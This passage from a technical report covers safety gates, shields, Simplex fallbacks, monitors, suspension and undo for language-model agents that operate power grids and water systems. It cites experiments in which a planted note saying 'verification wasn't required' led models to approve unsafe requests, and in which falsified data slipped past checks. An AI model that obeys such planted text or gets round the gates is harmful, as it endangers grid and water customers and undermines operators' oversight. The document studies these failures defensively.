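Here f(x, u) is the state that the gate predicts after the action, and f_c(x, u) is the state it predicts if component c then fails. The second condition is the N-1 test that grid operators already use, applied to the predicted state.

### Two lines and one meter

Suppose two identical power lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, share a load of 120 megawatts, so each carries 60. An agent proposes disconnecting one for maintenance. The gate removes that line from its model and calculates that the other line would carry all 120 megawatts. This exceeds the line's rating, so the gate blocks the action.

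The condition about failures is harder to apply. Before the agent acts, losing either line would already overload the other. A gate that applied the condition strictly would therefore block a step that cuts the load from 120 to 110 megawatts, although the step helps, so the rule needs an exception for actions that reduce a violation. Even at 90 megawatts, opening one line means that a fault on the other would cut off the whole load. To maintain its lines, a company has to accept that risk for a few hours and remove the loss of the remaining line from the list of failures the gate checks.

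Suppose the company has done so, and the meter measuring the total load wrongly reports 90 megawatts. The agent concludes that one line is enough. The gate calculates that the line, which is rated at 100 megawatts, will carry 90, and approves the action. Both calculations are correct for the reported load, but the line now carries 120 megawatts.

### Fixed rules and interlocks

An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold. For the pumping station, one interlock prevents the pump from starting while the outlet valve is closed, and another prevents the valve from closing while the pump is running. Neither needs a prediction, because the designers worked out beforehand that running the pump with the valve closed is dangerous.

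Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may be too complex to verify, but two rules must always hold: the roads never both have green, and both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Let p mean that such a vehicle is approaching, and let h and f mean that the controller wants green for the highway and the farm road. The corrected outputs are:

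h′ = not p and h

f′ = not p and not h and f

If the controller selects green for both roads, the highway gets green and the farm road gets red. An engineer can check every case by hand because p, h and f have only eight combinations.

Another rule requires both lights to be red before green passes from one road to the other. The formulas can't enforce this because they have no record of which road just had green, so enforcing it requires a component with memory.

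Fixed rules also work poorly when the safety of an action depends on a quantity that varies. "Never open both lines" is a good interlock for the two-line example, but whether one line is enough depends on the load. A rule strict enough for the highest load of the year would also block maintenance on days when one line is enough.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one that takes over when necessary. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi designed it so that factories could upgrade control software without stopping production (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but copies share their design errors, and voting obstructs upgrades. If the new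 version is on a minority of the computers, it is always outvoted, and if it is on a majority, one bug brings down the system.

Sha and colleagues therefore monitor the equipment rather than comparing the programs' outputs. They divide its states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. The simple controller has to take over early enough to avoid a mishap.

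How early that is depends on the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy all safety constraints and operating limits. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system in recoverable states from that point on.

Suppose the water in a reservoir must stay below 4.9 metres. The inlet valve takes six minutes to close, and the level rises by at most 2 centimetres a minute. The simple controller only closes the valve. A level of 4.8 metres is admissible but not recoverable, since the water could rise another 12 centimetres before the valve has closed. The recoverable set ends at 4.78 metres. If the decision module, the component that chooses between the controllers, checks once a minute, it has to allow for one more minute of inflow and switch to the simple controller at 4.76 metres.

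The sequence is then:

1. The agent proposes a valve position.
2. The decision module tests whether the level would still be recoverable at the next check.
3. If so, the agent's command goes to the valve. If not, the simple controller closes it.
4. The agent regains control after the level has settled.

Handing control back too early can make the system switch back and forth between the two controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a 2025 paper on vehicles that follow a set path, bases the decision to hand control back on a minimum average time between switches.

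Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs a single predefined manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up.

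Simplex can handle an agent's failure to act, which a gate that only examines commands cannot. Its decision module monitors the level directly, so it closes the valve even if the agent has crashed and sends no commands.

Working out the recoverable set takes some arithmetic for one reservoir, but may be impractical for a grid with thousands of switches. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this difficulty still limits how well engineers can design the switching logic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid part of the work by checking safety during operation, so nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft under neural-network control did not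 collide, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

### Shielding

A shield changes an agent's choice only when that choice is unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for software that learns by trial and error. Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, 0 to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each change.

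The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out, and fill the tank. A rule that blocked the valve from opening only at 100 litres would not prevent this.

A program works out the number 93 from the safety rules and a rough model of the tank, both written by engineers. It treats them as a game with 602 states. At each step, the tank behaves as badly as the model allows, and the valve responds. The program finds every state from which the valve can keep the tank from ever overflowing or running dry. The shield then permits any action that is certain to lead to one of those states.

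A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after it and replace an unsafe choice. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when the model of the tank makes this necessary.

The proof holds only while the tank behaves as the model describes. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank. The published method treats any observed departure from the model as a win for the controller, so from then on the shield blocks nothing. That makes sense in a proof, which covers only behaviour the model allows, but in a plant a departure should trigger an alarm and a switch to a simpler controller.

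Replacing an action also suits some tasks better than others. Bloem and colleagues contrast shields with earlier methods that halt a program when it breaks a rule. Halting would not work for a traffic light, which must always show something. But if an agent were following a switching plan and a shield opened switch 7 instead of switch 9 without reporting the change, the next step would start from a state that the agent has no record of. For this kind of agent, it is usually safer to refuse the action and return the reason.

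### TwinGridShield

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate for language-model agents that operate a power grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment and can propose only four kinds of action: change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of a customer load, or do nothing. The gate checks that the command is well formed, then applies it to a copy of the grid's current state and recalculates the power flows.

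The command goes through only if the grid stays connected, no line exceeds its rating, every generator stays within its limits, and cuts to supply stay within a fixed limit. Otherwise the command is blocked, and a person or a separately certified controller receives the list of violated limits. A tamper-evident log records every decision.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside its envelope, assuming that every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. A company can enforce the first two assumptions with credentials and network design, but no model of a real grid predicts those quantities exactly.

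The test used a standard network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. A program proposed actions at random, with no language model involved. The chance of an unsafe action was 84% in 500 trials that imitated a manipulated agent and 6% in 500 ordinary trials. The 84% is a setting of the program, so it doesn't measure how often real agents are manipulated.

| Policy | Unsafe actions executed in the 500 manipulated trials | Unsafe actions executed in all 1,000 trials | Delay in the slowest 5% of cases |
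|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 421 | 46.1% | 0.31 ms or more |
| Check the format only | 421 | 46.1% | 0.48 ms or more |
| Filter suspicious text | 210 | 25.0% | 0.41 ms or more |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0% | 0.44 ms or more |

None of the four policies blocked a safe action in the ordinary trials. TwinGridShield's median delay was 0.18 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model needs to produce a command. A larger grid or a fuller calculation would increase the delay.

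The zero is less impressive than it looks because the program that labelled actions as unsafe used the same model, data and limits as the gate. The result therefore confirms only that the code follows its own rule. Rafy says so plainly and treats a second experiment as the main evidence.

In that experiment, the gate's model of the grid stayed the same while the true grid differed from it. When the real loads deviated from the measured ones by up to 5%, 10% and 20%, the gate accepted 1.9%, 4.0% and 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the real line ratings were 5%, 10% and 20% lower than the recorded ones, it accepted 10.2%, 16.9% and 30.1%. Errors in individual loads partly cancel out, whereas the rating errors all overstated how much the lines could carry.

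The gate checks one action at a time and doesn't test what would happen if equipment then failed, so it implements only the first condition of the formal rule. It also doesn't account for voltage, the seconds before the grid settles, or outdated switch positions. The line ratings were invented for the experiment.

### Checks that share evidence

Xia starts from shared-evidence failures, in which false data or records lead a gate to approve an action that violates the real grid's limits. The agent makes the same error because it uses the same data.

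The solar-export experiment tested a range of gates with 1,654 requests on a simulated feeder with 26 plants and a voltage limit of 105% of normal. In some cases, an attacker falsified the data that the plants report, but kept the changes small enough to pass the usual statistical tests for bad measurements. In others, the company's records contained ordinary mistakes. All the gates in the table include those statistical tests.

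| Gate | Unsafe approved, falsified data | Unsafe approved, wrong phase in records | Unsafe approved, wrong line impedance in records | Safe rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the company's model | 95% | 42% | 24% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 0% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar plants | 94% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
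| Customer meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 24% | 4% |
| Limit recalculated from customer meters | 3% | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| The same, plus a trial step | 3% | 12% | 10% | 22% |

Wider margins improved safety mainly by making the check refuse safe requests. Taking a second reading from the plants gave almost no protection against falsified data, because the attacker controlled that reading too.

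The best results came from four customer meters that the attacker couldn't reach, and they depended on how the gate used the readings. Comparing the meters with the estimated voltage caught few problems, since a small deliberate error can hide within a meter's normal inaccuracy. The better gate ignores the estimated voltage and recalculates the limit at each meter:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%

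If a meter reads 104.4% and the model predicts a rise of 1 percentage point, the gate rejects the request, even if the estimate for that point is 103.8%, which would have passed.

Adding the four readings to the general estimate of the grid's state worked less well. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false rejections, the improved estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the recalculated limit. The two-line example shows why. Suppose separate meters on the lines read 60 megawatts each, for a total of 120. If the gate averages this total with three figures that all come from the faulty load meter, it gets (120 + 3 × 90) / 4 = 97.5 megawatts and approves the action. It would block the action if it tested the 120 directly against the rating.

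Ordinary record errors were harder to catch than the attack. A wrong phase label causes errors in both the gate's model and the interpretation of the meter readings, because the same records list which meter is on which phase. The trial step helps here because the gate releases a quarter or half of the requested power and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction.

Even with independent meters, the predicted rise still relied partly on the plants' own reports, and an attack that exploited this got 87% of unsafe requests past the best gate. Xia then calculated the rise from the company's own commands to the plants, which reduced the figure to 20%.

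The better gate rejected about a fifth of safe requests, but every request tested was within 1% of the voltage limit. The version without the trial step rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those furthest from it. The calculation takes 0.2 milliseconds, but fetching readings from customer meters takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for a request to export solar power but far too slow for clearing a fault. The study covers one feeder, tests single moments rather than sequences, and assumes the attacker has a limited set of attacks, so 3% and 20% are not general failure rates.

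Agreement between an agent and a gate is still evidence against errors that they don't share. If the agent confuses lines 14 and 41 or gets its arithmetic wrong, a gate that recalculates everything is likely to get a different result. But agreement isn't evidence that the data they share are correct. Suppose the shared data are false in 1% of cases, and that the agent and gate then both approve an unsafe action. In the other cases, the agent proposes an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the gate misses 1% of those. The combined failure rate is about 1% + 0.05% = 1.05%. A second gate of the same quality that reads the same data would reduce this only to about 1.0005%, whereas a separate meter could reduce the 1% caused by false data.

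### A second language model as the checker

A company could also ask a second language model to review each action. The second model would need no model of the grid and could read the crew's message as well as the command. But a language model generates correct and invented figures in the same way, as Rojas and colleagues point out, so its approval doesn't show that anyone has calculated the flow on the remaining line. Its verdict can also change between runs, and text in a work order can manipulate the second model as easily as it manipulates the agent.

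In Xia's tests, Claude models without a gate checked customer meters on their own in 89% to 100% of cases, and none of their decisions caused a violation in 174 unsafe requests with falsified data. But when the data included a note that verification wasn't required, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Wrong phase labels led to another five violations. Applying the gate to the agents' decisions prevented seven of these eight violations and caused no new ones.

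The agents also released less solar power than the gate allowed. They released 68% to 76% of what was safe to release, compared with 96% for a simple script behind the same gate.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. They did so in 93% and 100% of cases respectively, and making the call compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory. Nearly all the remaining violations were actions that the gate had approved. Compulsory checks did prevent all 72 violations by a script that never called the gate on its own. A company can't know whether a future version of its agent will call the gate voluntarily, and compulsory checks lowered the two models' safe release by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

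Language models can still propose corrections for a solver to test. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a language model revises unsafe switching actions from a learning program's past experience. A power-flow simulator validates each revision before the program learns from it.

A second model is most useful where no calculation applies. A power-flow program can't detect that "ready to switch off" describes a plan, not a completed step, but another model might. It might also misinterpret the message in the same way as the first model, particularly if it is a copy. The company should therefore let the reviewing model block an action or refer it to a person, but never let it approve an action that the deterministic gate has rejected.

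### Output in a checkable grammar

A gate can only check commands it can interpret. Restricting an agent to a small grammar, a set of rules for which strings of text count as valid commands, removes most of the ambiguity in its commands.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) applies such checks to wildfire shutoffs, when a utility switches off lines in dry, windy areas. Switching off, or "opening", a few more lines can sometimes relieve the rest of the grid. The language model may output only commands such as "open(S6:135)", which opens line 135 in corridor 6, or "do_nothing". A program then checks that the text follows the grammar, that each line is still available for switching, and that the plan opens no more than three lines. If the model generates several candidate plans and none passes, the system does nothing.

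These checks don't establish that a plan works. On a network with 118 buses, the power-flow calculation found no solution for half the plans from the untrained model, which can mean that the grid couldn't operate in that configuration. Training on examples from an optimisation program reduced the failures to less than 10%, and a small conventional neural network failed least often. In Rafy's experiment, the format check stopped none of the 421 unsafe actions because all were well formed.

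The grammar is useful mainly because it makes the physical check possible. Its default is to do nothing, which is safe when the grid is in a safe state but may not be after a shutoff, when some lines may already be overloaded.

### Safety systems that stay separate

The pumping station's safety instrumented system has to remain independent of both the agent and the gate, because the gate is a program that can stop running. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects equipment only from faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module, the equipment loses that protection.

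Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify in the simple, trusted part of such a system: faults in the complex part can't corrupt it, it always runs on time, and it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. Engineers can get closer to this by building the trusted part directly into a chip, where an operating-system fault can't affect it, but a hard-wired pressure switch gives the same protection with far less effort.

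The gate and the safety system should also have separate sensors, even though sharing them would be cheaper. If they shared a pressure sensor and it stuck at a low value, the gate would accept a command to run the pump against a closed valve, and the safety system would fail to stop it. The gate also shouldn't be able to change the safety system's limits, because a single wrong setting in the gate could then disable both.

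In the two-line example, the separate layer is a protection relay with its own current sensor, so the faulty load meter doesn't affect it. If the relay's overload setting is low enough, it disconnects the line before the conductor overheats, and the whole load then loses its supply. An independent safety system can prevent damage, but often by shutting something down, so the company still needs a gate that blocks most bad commands before the safety system has to act.

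### Constraints and invariants in databases

A database can apply the same rule to records. The state x is the contents of the tables, the action u is a transaction, and the safe envelope is the set of contents that satisfy the rules. A constraint is a rule that the database itself enforces. An invariant is any condition that must always hold and may involve several tables.

Suppose the electricity company doesn't allow a line to have the status "in service" while a permit for work on it is open. When an agent asks to put line 14 back in service, the database makes the change provisionally, counts the open permits for line 14 and rolls the transaction back if it finds any. The database can enforce rules about order in the same way. If a permit can become "closed" only after the crew has signed off, the database rejects an agent's attempt to close it earlier.

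The database inspects the actual next state of its own contents before committing a write, so it doesn't need to predict that state. The assumption of exact prediction, which no grid model meets, therefore holds here. But the guarantee covers only the records, so detecting a false "de-energised" status still requires a measurement from outside the database.

Simultaneous changes can also violate an invariant. Suppose a station must always have at least one of its two pumps available, and two agents each take a different pump out of service at the same time. The check in each transaction shows the other pump as available, so both transactions commit and the station has no available pump. Many databases allow this under their default settings and prevent it only in a stricter mode that gives the same result as running the transactions one after another.

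A gate for physical equipment has the same problem. With a load of 80 megawatts, opening either of the two lines alone is safe. If two agents each propose opening a different line and the gate checks both requests against the same snapshot, it approves both and the load loses its supply. The gate has to finish one action and update its data before it checks the next.

Constraints also can't reject a row that was never written. If an agent never enters a crew's permit for line 14, the database has no open permit for that line, and the rule that should keep it out of service allows the control room to switch it back on.

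## Stopping, undoing and recovering from erroneous actions

Once an erroneous action has got past the gate, what the company can still do depends on how far the effects have spread. People use the word "undo" for four different things:

- Cancelling means withdrawing an action before it takes effect.
- Restoring means returning a system to an earlier state.
- Compensating means taking a second action that offsets the effects of one the company can no longer cancel.
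- Reaching a safe state means bringing equipment or a process to a condition in which it does no further harm, even if that differs from the earlier condition.

The table applies these to five erroneous actions at a utility.

| Erroneous action | Cancel | Restore | Compensate | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted table | Roll back the open transaction | Recover the table from a backup | Re-enter records from emails and receipts | Stop the programs that use the table |
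| Sent payment | Withdraw it before the bank processes it | Impossible without the recipient's bank | Ask for the money back | Block further payments |
| Wrong tariff for 40,000 customers | Discard the change before the billing run | Reset the tariff | Send refunds and corrected bills | Stop the billing run |
| Opened breaker | Block the command at the gate | Close the breaker after checks | Pay customers for the outage | Often the open position itself |
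| Chemical overdose in drinking water | Reject the new dose before the pump receives it | Impossible once the chemical has dissolved | Dilute or drain the water, hand out bottled water | Stop the dosing pump and close the outlet |

### Restoring the record does not restore the world

Suppose an agent at the water company sets the tariff to $4 per cubic metre instead of $3 for 40,000 customers, who each use 10 cubic metres a month. Resetting the tariff takes one command, but if the bills have already gone out, it doesn't refund the 40,000 × 10 × $1 = $400,000 that customers were overcharged. Some customers will also have paid overdraft fees because of the higher bills. The company should add a dated correction rather than overwrite the wrong value, which it needs to work out who is owed a refund.

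The gap is wider for the chemical. Suppose an agent raises the dose of disinfectant from 1 to 5 milligrams per litre, and 1,000 cubic metres of water reach the reservoir before an operator resets it. To bring that water down to 1.5 milligrams per litre, the company has to mix in V cubic metres of correctly dosed water:

(1,000 × 5 + V × 1) / (1,000 + V) = 1.5

V = 7,000

At 500 cubic metres an hour, this takes 14 hours. If the reservoir has no room for the water, the company has to drain it instead.

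*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise rating each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The reversibility rating needs a time limit, because an action's class can change. A tariff change is reversible until the billing run starts, and after that the company can only compensate for it.

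### Undoing changes in a database

A dry run calculates what a command would change without making the changes. If an agent is supposed to move 400 customers to a trial tariff and the dry run lists 40,000, a program can stop the command before it runs. In the DataTalks.Club deletion, nobody read such a list. The data can change between the dry run and the real run, so the real command should count the rows it changes and roll back if the number differs.

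An agent can also work on a separate copy of the data. Programs check the copy and then merge the agent's changes into the live database. If a clerk has changed one of the same rows in the meantime, the merge should stop and show both versions, so that the agent's older data does not overwrite the clerk's. Actions outside the copy, such as sending an email, still take effect immediately.

With delayed deletion, the database hides a deleted row immediately but removes it later, for example after 30 days. This works if the delay is longer than people take to notice the loss, and if the agent's credentials don't allow it to shorten the delay.

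Point-in-time recovery uses a full backup and a log of every change since. Suppose a company makes a backup at 2:00, an agent deletes a table at 10:07, and someone notices at 11:30. The database software loads the backup and replays the log up to the moment before the deletion. If the company put this version into service, it would lose 83 minutes of legitimate work in every other table. It is usually better to recover the old version beside the live database and copy over only the missing table. Someone still has to deal with the changes that programs made while the table was gone.

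A live replica, which many companies keep in case a server fails, repeats a deletion within seconds, so it can't replace a backup. Snapshots that are deleted with the database, as Grigorev's were, don't help either. The backup should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach, with a setting that prevents anyone from deleting it before a fixed date. The company should also practise restoring the database from it, to check that the backup works and see how many hours the restoration takes.

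None of these methods detects a false entry. If an agent records the wrong pressure rating for a valve in March and an engineer notices the error in October, every backup made since March contains the wrong rating.

### A saga that fails at the fourth step

A single transaction can't cover a task that involves a supplier, a text-message service and a maintenance database, because each of them commits its own changes. A saga divides such a task into steps that commit separately and pairs each step with a compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. If step j fails, the software carries out the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

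T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Here Tᵢ is step i and Cᵢ is its compensating action.

Suppose an agent at the water company arranges the repair of pump 2 for Tuesday.

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Book a crew | Release the crew |
| 2. Order a seal | Cancel the order |
| 3. Text 300 customers to expect low pressure | Text them a correction |
| 4. Hire a temporary pump | Cancel the hire |
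| 5. Mark pump 2 as out of service from Tuesday | Mark it as available |

The software can't hire a pump because the supplier has none free on Tuesday. It texts the correction to the 300 customers and then tries to cancel the order for the seal. The supplier refuses because the seal is already on a van.

The software needs a plan for when a compensating action fails. If the supplier's website is briefly down, the software can try again. A refusal is permanent, so the software needs an alternative, such as returning the seal for a partial refund or putting it into stock. If the alternative fails too, it should hand the case to a person. Meanwhile, it should release the crew, because that doesn't depend on the seal. Chang and Geng record such dependencies in a graph, so that the software can work out which compensating actions a failure requires. The final status should be "one order outstanding",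 because nobody would look for the seal if the status were "rolled back".

The steps in the example are also in a poor order. The agent can't undo a text message to customers, so it should secure the temporary pump before sending one. In general, the steps that are hardest to compensate for should come last.

Even when all of a saga's compensations succeed, some of its effects remain. For example, a scheduler may have turned away another job while the crew was booked. A transaction would have hidden the booking from the scheduler until the whole transaction committed, but each step of a saga is visible as soon as that step commits. Chang and Geng accept this weaker isolation in order to coordinate long tasks.

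A compensating action is also a write action, so it has to pass the same gates and permission checks as any other. It can be as serious a mistake as the action it is meant to undo, for example if the agent cancels the wrong order.

### Experiments with agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting an agent act first and having a person check the result, provided the person can undo the action. They argue that results are often easier to judge than proposed code. One of the two ways their software can undo a database change is to hold the transaction open until the user accepts the result. This guarantees a clean rollback but can make other users wait. If a supervisor goes to lunch before accepting a change to line 14, nobody else may be able to update that line for an hour.

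The other way is to commit the change at once and ask the language model to write a command that reverses it, though nobody can guarantee that the reversal is right. GoEX therefore tests both commands on a small artificial database in an isolated container. It also records which reversals worked, on the principle that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". That may be acceptable for chat messages, but not for a chemical dosing pump, where even one wrong reversal is too many. For such cases, Patil and colleagues let developers restrict the agent to actions with reversals written in advance. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements.

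Chang and Geng tested four language models on planning problems that change partway through. In one, friends are picking each other up for a wedding when an accident at 1:00 triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leaving for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that used such a false history to plan a recovery could compensate for a step that never happened, or repeat one that did. SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log outside the model, where a new plan can't alter them.

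The evidence for SagaLLM itself is thin. Chang and Geng write that only their system handled the accident correctly, but they also describe the schedule from OpenAI's o1 as feasible, though cautious. They give examples but no success rates, and they ran the tests in March 2025 on models that are now old.

STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services, using separate agents to detect, diagnose and fix a problem and another to undo failed fixes. Its central rule, transactional no-regression, is that an attempted repair must not leave the service worse than it was. If a repair makes things worse, the system rolls it back and can try something else from a known state. Chen and colleagues (2025) report that STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents on two sets of test problems. The rule depends on being able to restore the earlier state accurately, which is realistic for a cloud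 service's settings but not for physical actions such as releasing water from a treatment plant.

The most detailed measurements come from UndoBench, in which agents perform office and software tasks such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. Sah and colleagues ran every task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the tool made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the tasks they could do normally. When the software simply repeated failed calls, 53.3% of all runs ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge to a customer.

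The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better. They completed 79% of the normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered in only 21% of the tasks they could do.

Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table gives the two newer models' recovery rates on the four tasks that Sah and colleagues could interrupt at all three points.

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | Confirmation lost |
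|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an identifying key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry with a local journal of calls | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the result, then retry if necessary | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A key identifies a request, so a server that has already carried out the request can ignore a repeat. In the main experiment, only three of the 12 test tasks used servers that recognised keys. When Sah and colleagues added key recognition to all 12, recovery by the newer models rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. It is therefore more useful for a utility to find out whether its ordering system recognises keys than to compare models. However, UndoBench derives keys from the content of the call, so an agent that needs two identical seals in one task would get only one.

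Faults that interrupt an operation partway are harder to recover from because checking is not enough. In one task, the agent's software could detect what was already in place and finish the job, but in another, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. A utility that gives an agent a multi-step operation should therefore also give it an operation for cleaning up when the first is left half-finished.

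These results come from 12 tasks in simulated services, with one fault per run. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as a possible failure but did not test it, so their data include no case like the seal that nobody could cancel. They also left sagas out of the comparison because the agents had no compensating actions prepared in advance. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, the evidence for practices like these comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study of agent applications in production.

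### Detecting errors and suspending the agent

A company has to find an agent's changes before it can reverse them. If every write carries the agent's own identity, its model version and a task number, an engineer can list, for example, everything one version has changed since Monday. Patil and colleagues suggest a transaction number that lets a service roll back all of an agent's actions in a session together. The company also needs a log of reads to see which people and programs have relied on a false entry. In the example of line 14, that log would show that the scheduling program and the permit officer had relied on the wrong status.

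CISA and its partners recommend setting safe operating bounds that reveal when an AI system's behaviour drifts. Suppose the permit agent handles 200 messages a day and normally marks a line as de-energised in 3% of them, or six a day. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so it will rarely exceed 6 + 3 × 2.4 ≈ 13, which can serve as the alarm threshold. If a new model version raises the average to 16, the alarm is likely to go off on the first day. However, a single false entry on a typical day only raises the count from six to seven, which does not trigger the alarm.

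Catching a single error requires comparing what the agent wrote with data from another source, such as the SCADA readings for line 14. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using several independent monitors to check an agent's reports against system logs.

More monitoring also means more false alarms. If a company watches 20 daily counts and each has a 0.3% chance of crossing its limit by accident, it will get a false alarm about every 17 days. CISA and its partners warn that such alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime.

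A mild first response can limit that harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. After a statistical alarm, the permit agent could lose its write access but continue to answer questions. A confirmed false "de-energised" entry should suspend it completely.

When a company suspends an agent, it must stop the main program and any sub-agents, revoke the agent's tokens, and hold requests that are already waiting in a queue. Without that hold, an operator might approve a new pump setting ten minutes after the agent that requested it was shut down. Neither suspending the agent nor returning to an older version of it corrects earlier writes.

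When an agent is stopped, something else has to do its work. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, which assumes that staff still have the necessary skills. At the pumping station, the PLC can keep controlling the reservoir without the agent. But if the company suspends the agent for sending bad commands, the last starting level the PLC accepted may have come from one of them, so the PLC should return to a level that engineers have recorded as good.

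### Stopping halfway through a switching sequence

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that an agent should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This suits an agent that drafts work orders, because an unfinished draft does no harm. But stopping partway through a switching operation can leave the grid in an undesirable state.

The table shows what happens if the agent stops at each point in its three-step plan for repairing line 14.

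| Last completed action | Condition of the grid | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Feeder A supplies the homes | Wait |
| Link closed | Feeders A and B are joined | Open the link again, or open the far-end switch |
| Far-end switch opened | Feeder B supplies the homes, and line 14 is live from feeder A | Wait if feeder B is below its limit of 400 amps |
| Near-end switch opened | Line 14 is disconnected | Wait |

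The dangerous point to stop is after closing the link. While the feeders are joined, a fault on either can cut off the customers of both, and current can flow from one substation to the other through lines not built for it. Operators accept these risks for the short time it takes to transfer the homes. If the company suspends the agent then and waits for a supervisor, the feeders could stay joined for an hour.

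Before the first switch moves, the company should therefore work out how to reach a safe state from every point in the plan. A conventional program with its own credentials should carry out the recovery, just as the simple controller takes over in the Simplex architecture. For example, if no valid command arrives within 60 seconds after the link closes, the program reopens it.

Before the program opens the link, it has to read the actual switch positions. Suppose the agent had already opened the far-end switch, but the confirmation was lost. The homes then depend entirely on feeder B, and opening the link would cut them off.

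A safe state may also be temporary. Stopping the dosing pump ends an overdose, but if water keeps flowing, customers soon receive water with no disinfectant. The operators have to close the outlet too, and then homes can draw only on the water stored further down the network. A plan for a safe state should include how long it lasts and what happens next.

### Estimating the damage

A simple formula helps a company decide where to spend its effort:

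expected damage per year = errors per year × harm per hour × (hours to detection + hours to recovery)

The figures in the table are invented. For the wrong tariff, 1,000 bills go out each hour and each wrong one costs $6 to correct. The recovery time covers finding the cause and stopping the billing run.

| Error | Errors per year | Harm per hour | Detection | Recovery | Expected damage per year |
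|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tariff | 0.5 | $6,000 | 24 hours | 4 hours | $84,000 |
| Deleted table | 0.2 | $2,000 | 0.5 hours | 24 hours | $9,800 |
| Opened breaker, 2,000 homes | 1 | 2,000 customer-hours | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 333 customer-hours |

Detecting the deleted table faster would save almost nothing, and the company should work on restoring its backups more quickly. Most of the damage from the wrong tariff comes from the day that passes before anyone notices. If a program compares the first bills with last month's, the company might detect the error within an hour and stop the run an hour later, which would cut the expected damage to $6,000.

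To get the same result from a better agent, the company would have to reduce the error rate 14-fold, to one wrong tariff in 28 years. It would need about 84 years of live use without an error to show that rate with 95% confidence. The comparison program takes perhaps a week to write, and the company can test it in an afternoon by entering a wrong tariff into a copy of the billing system.

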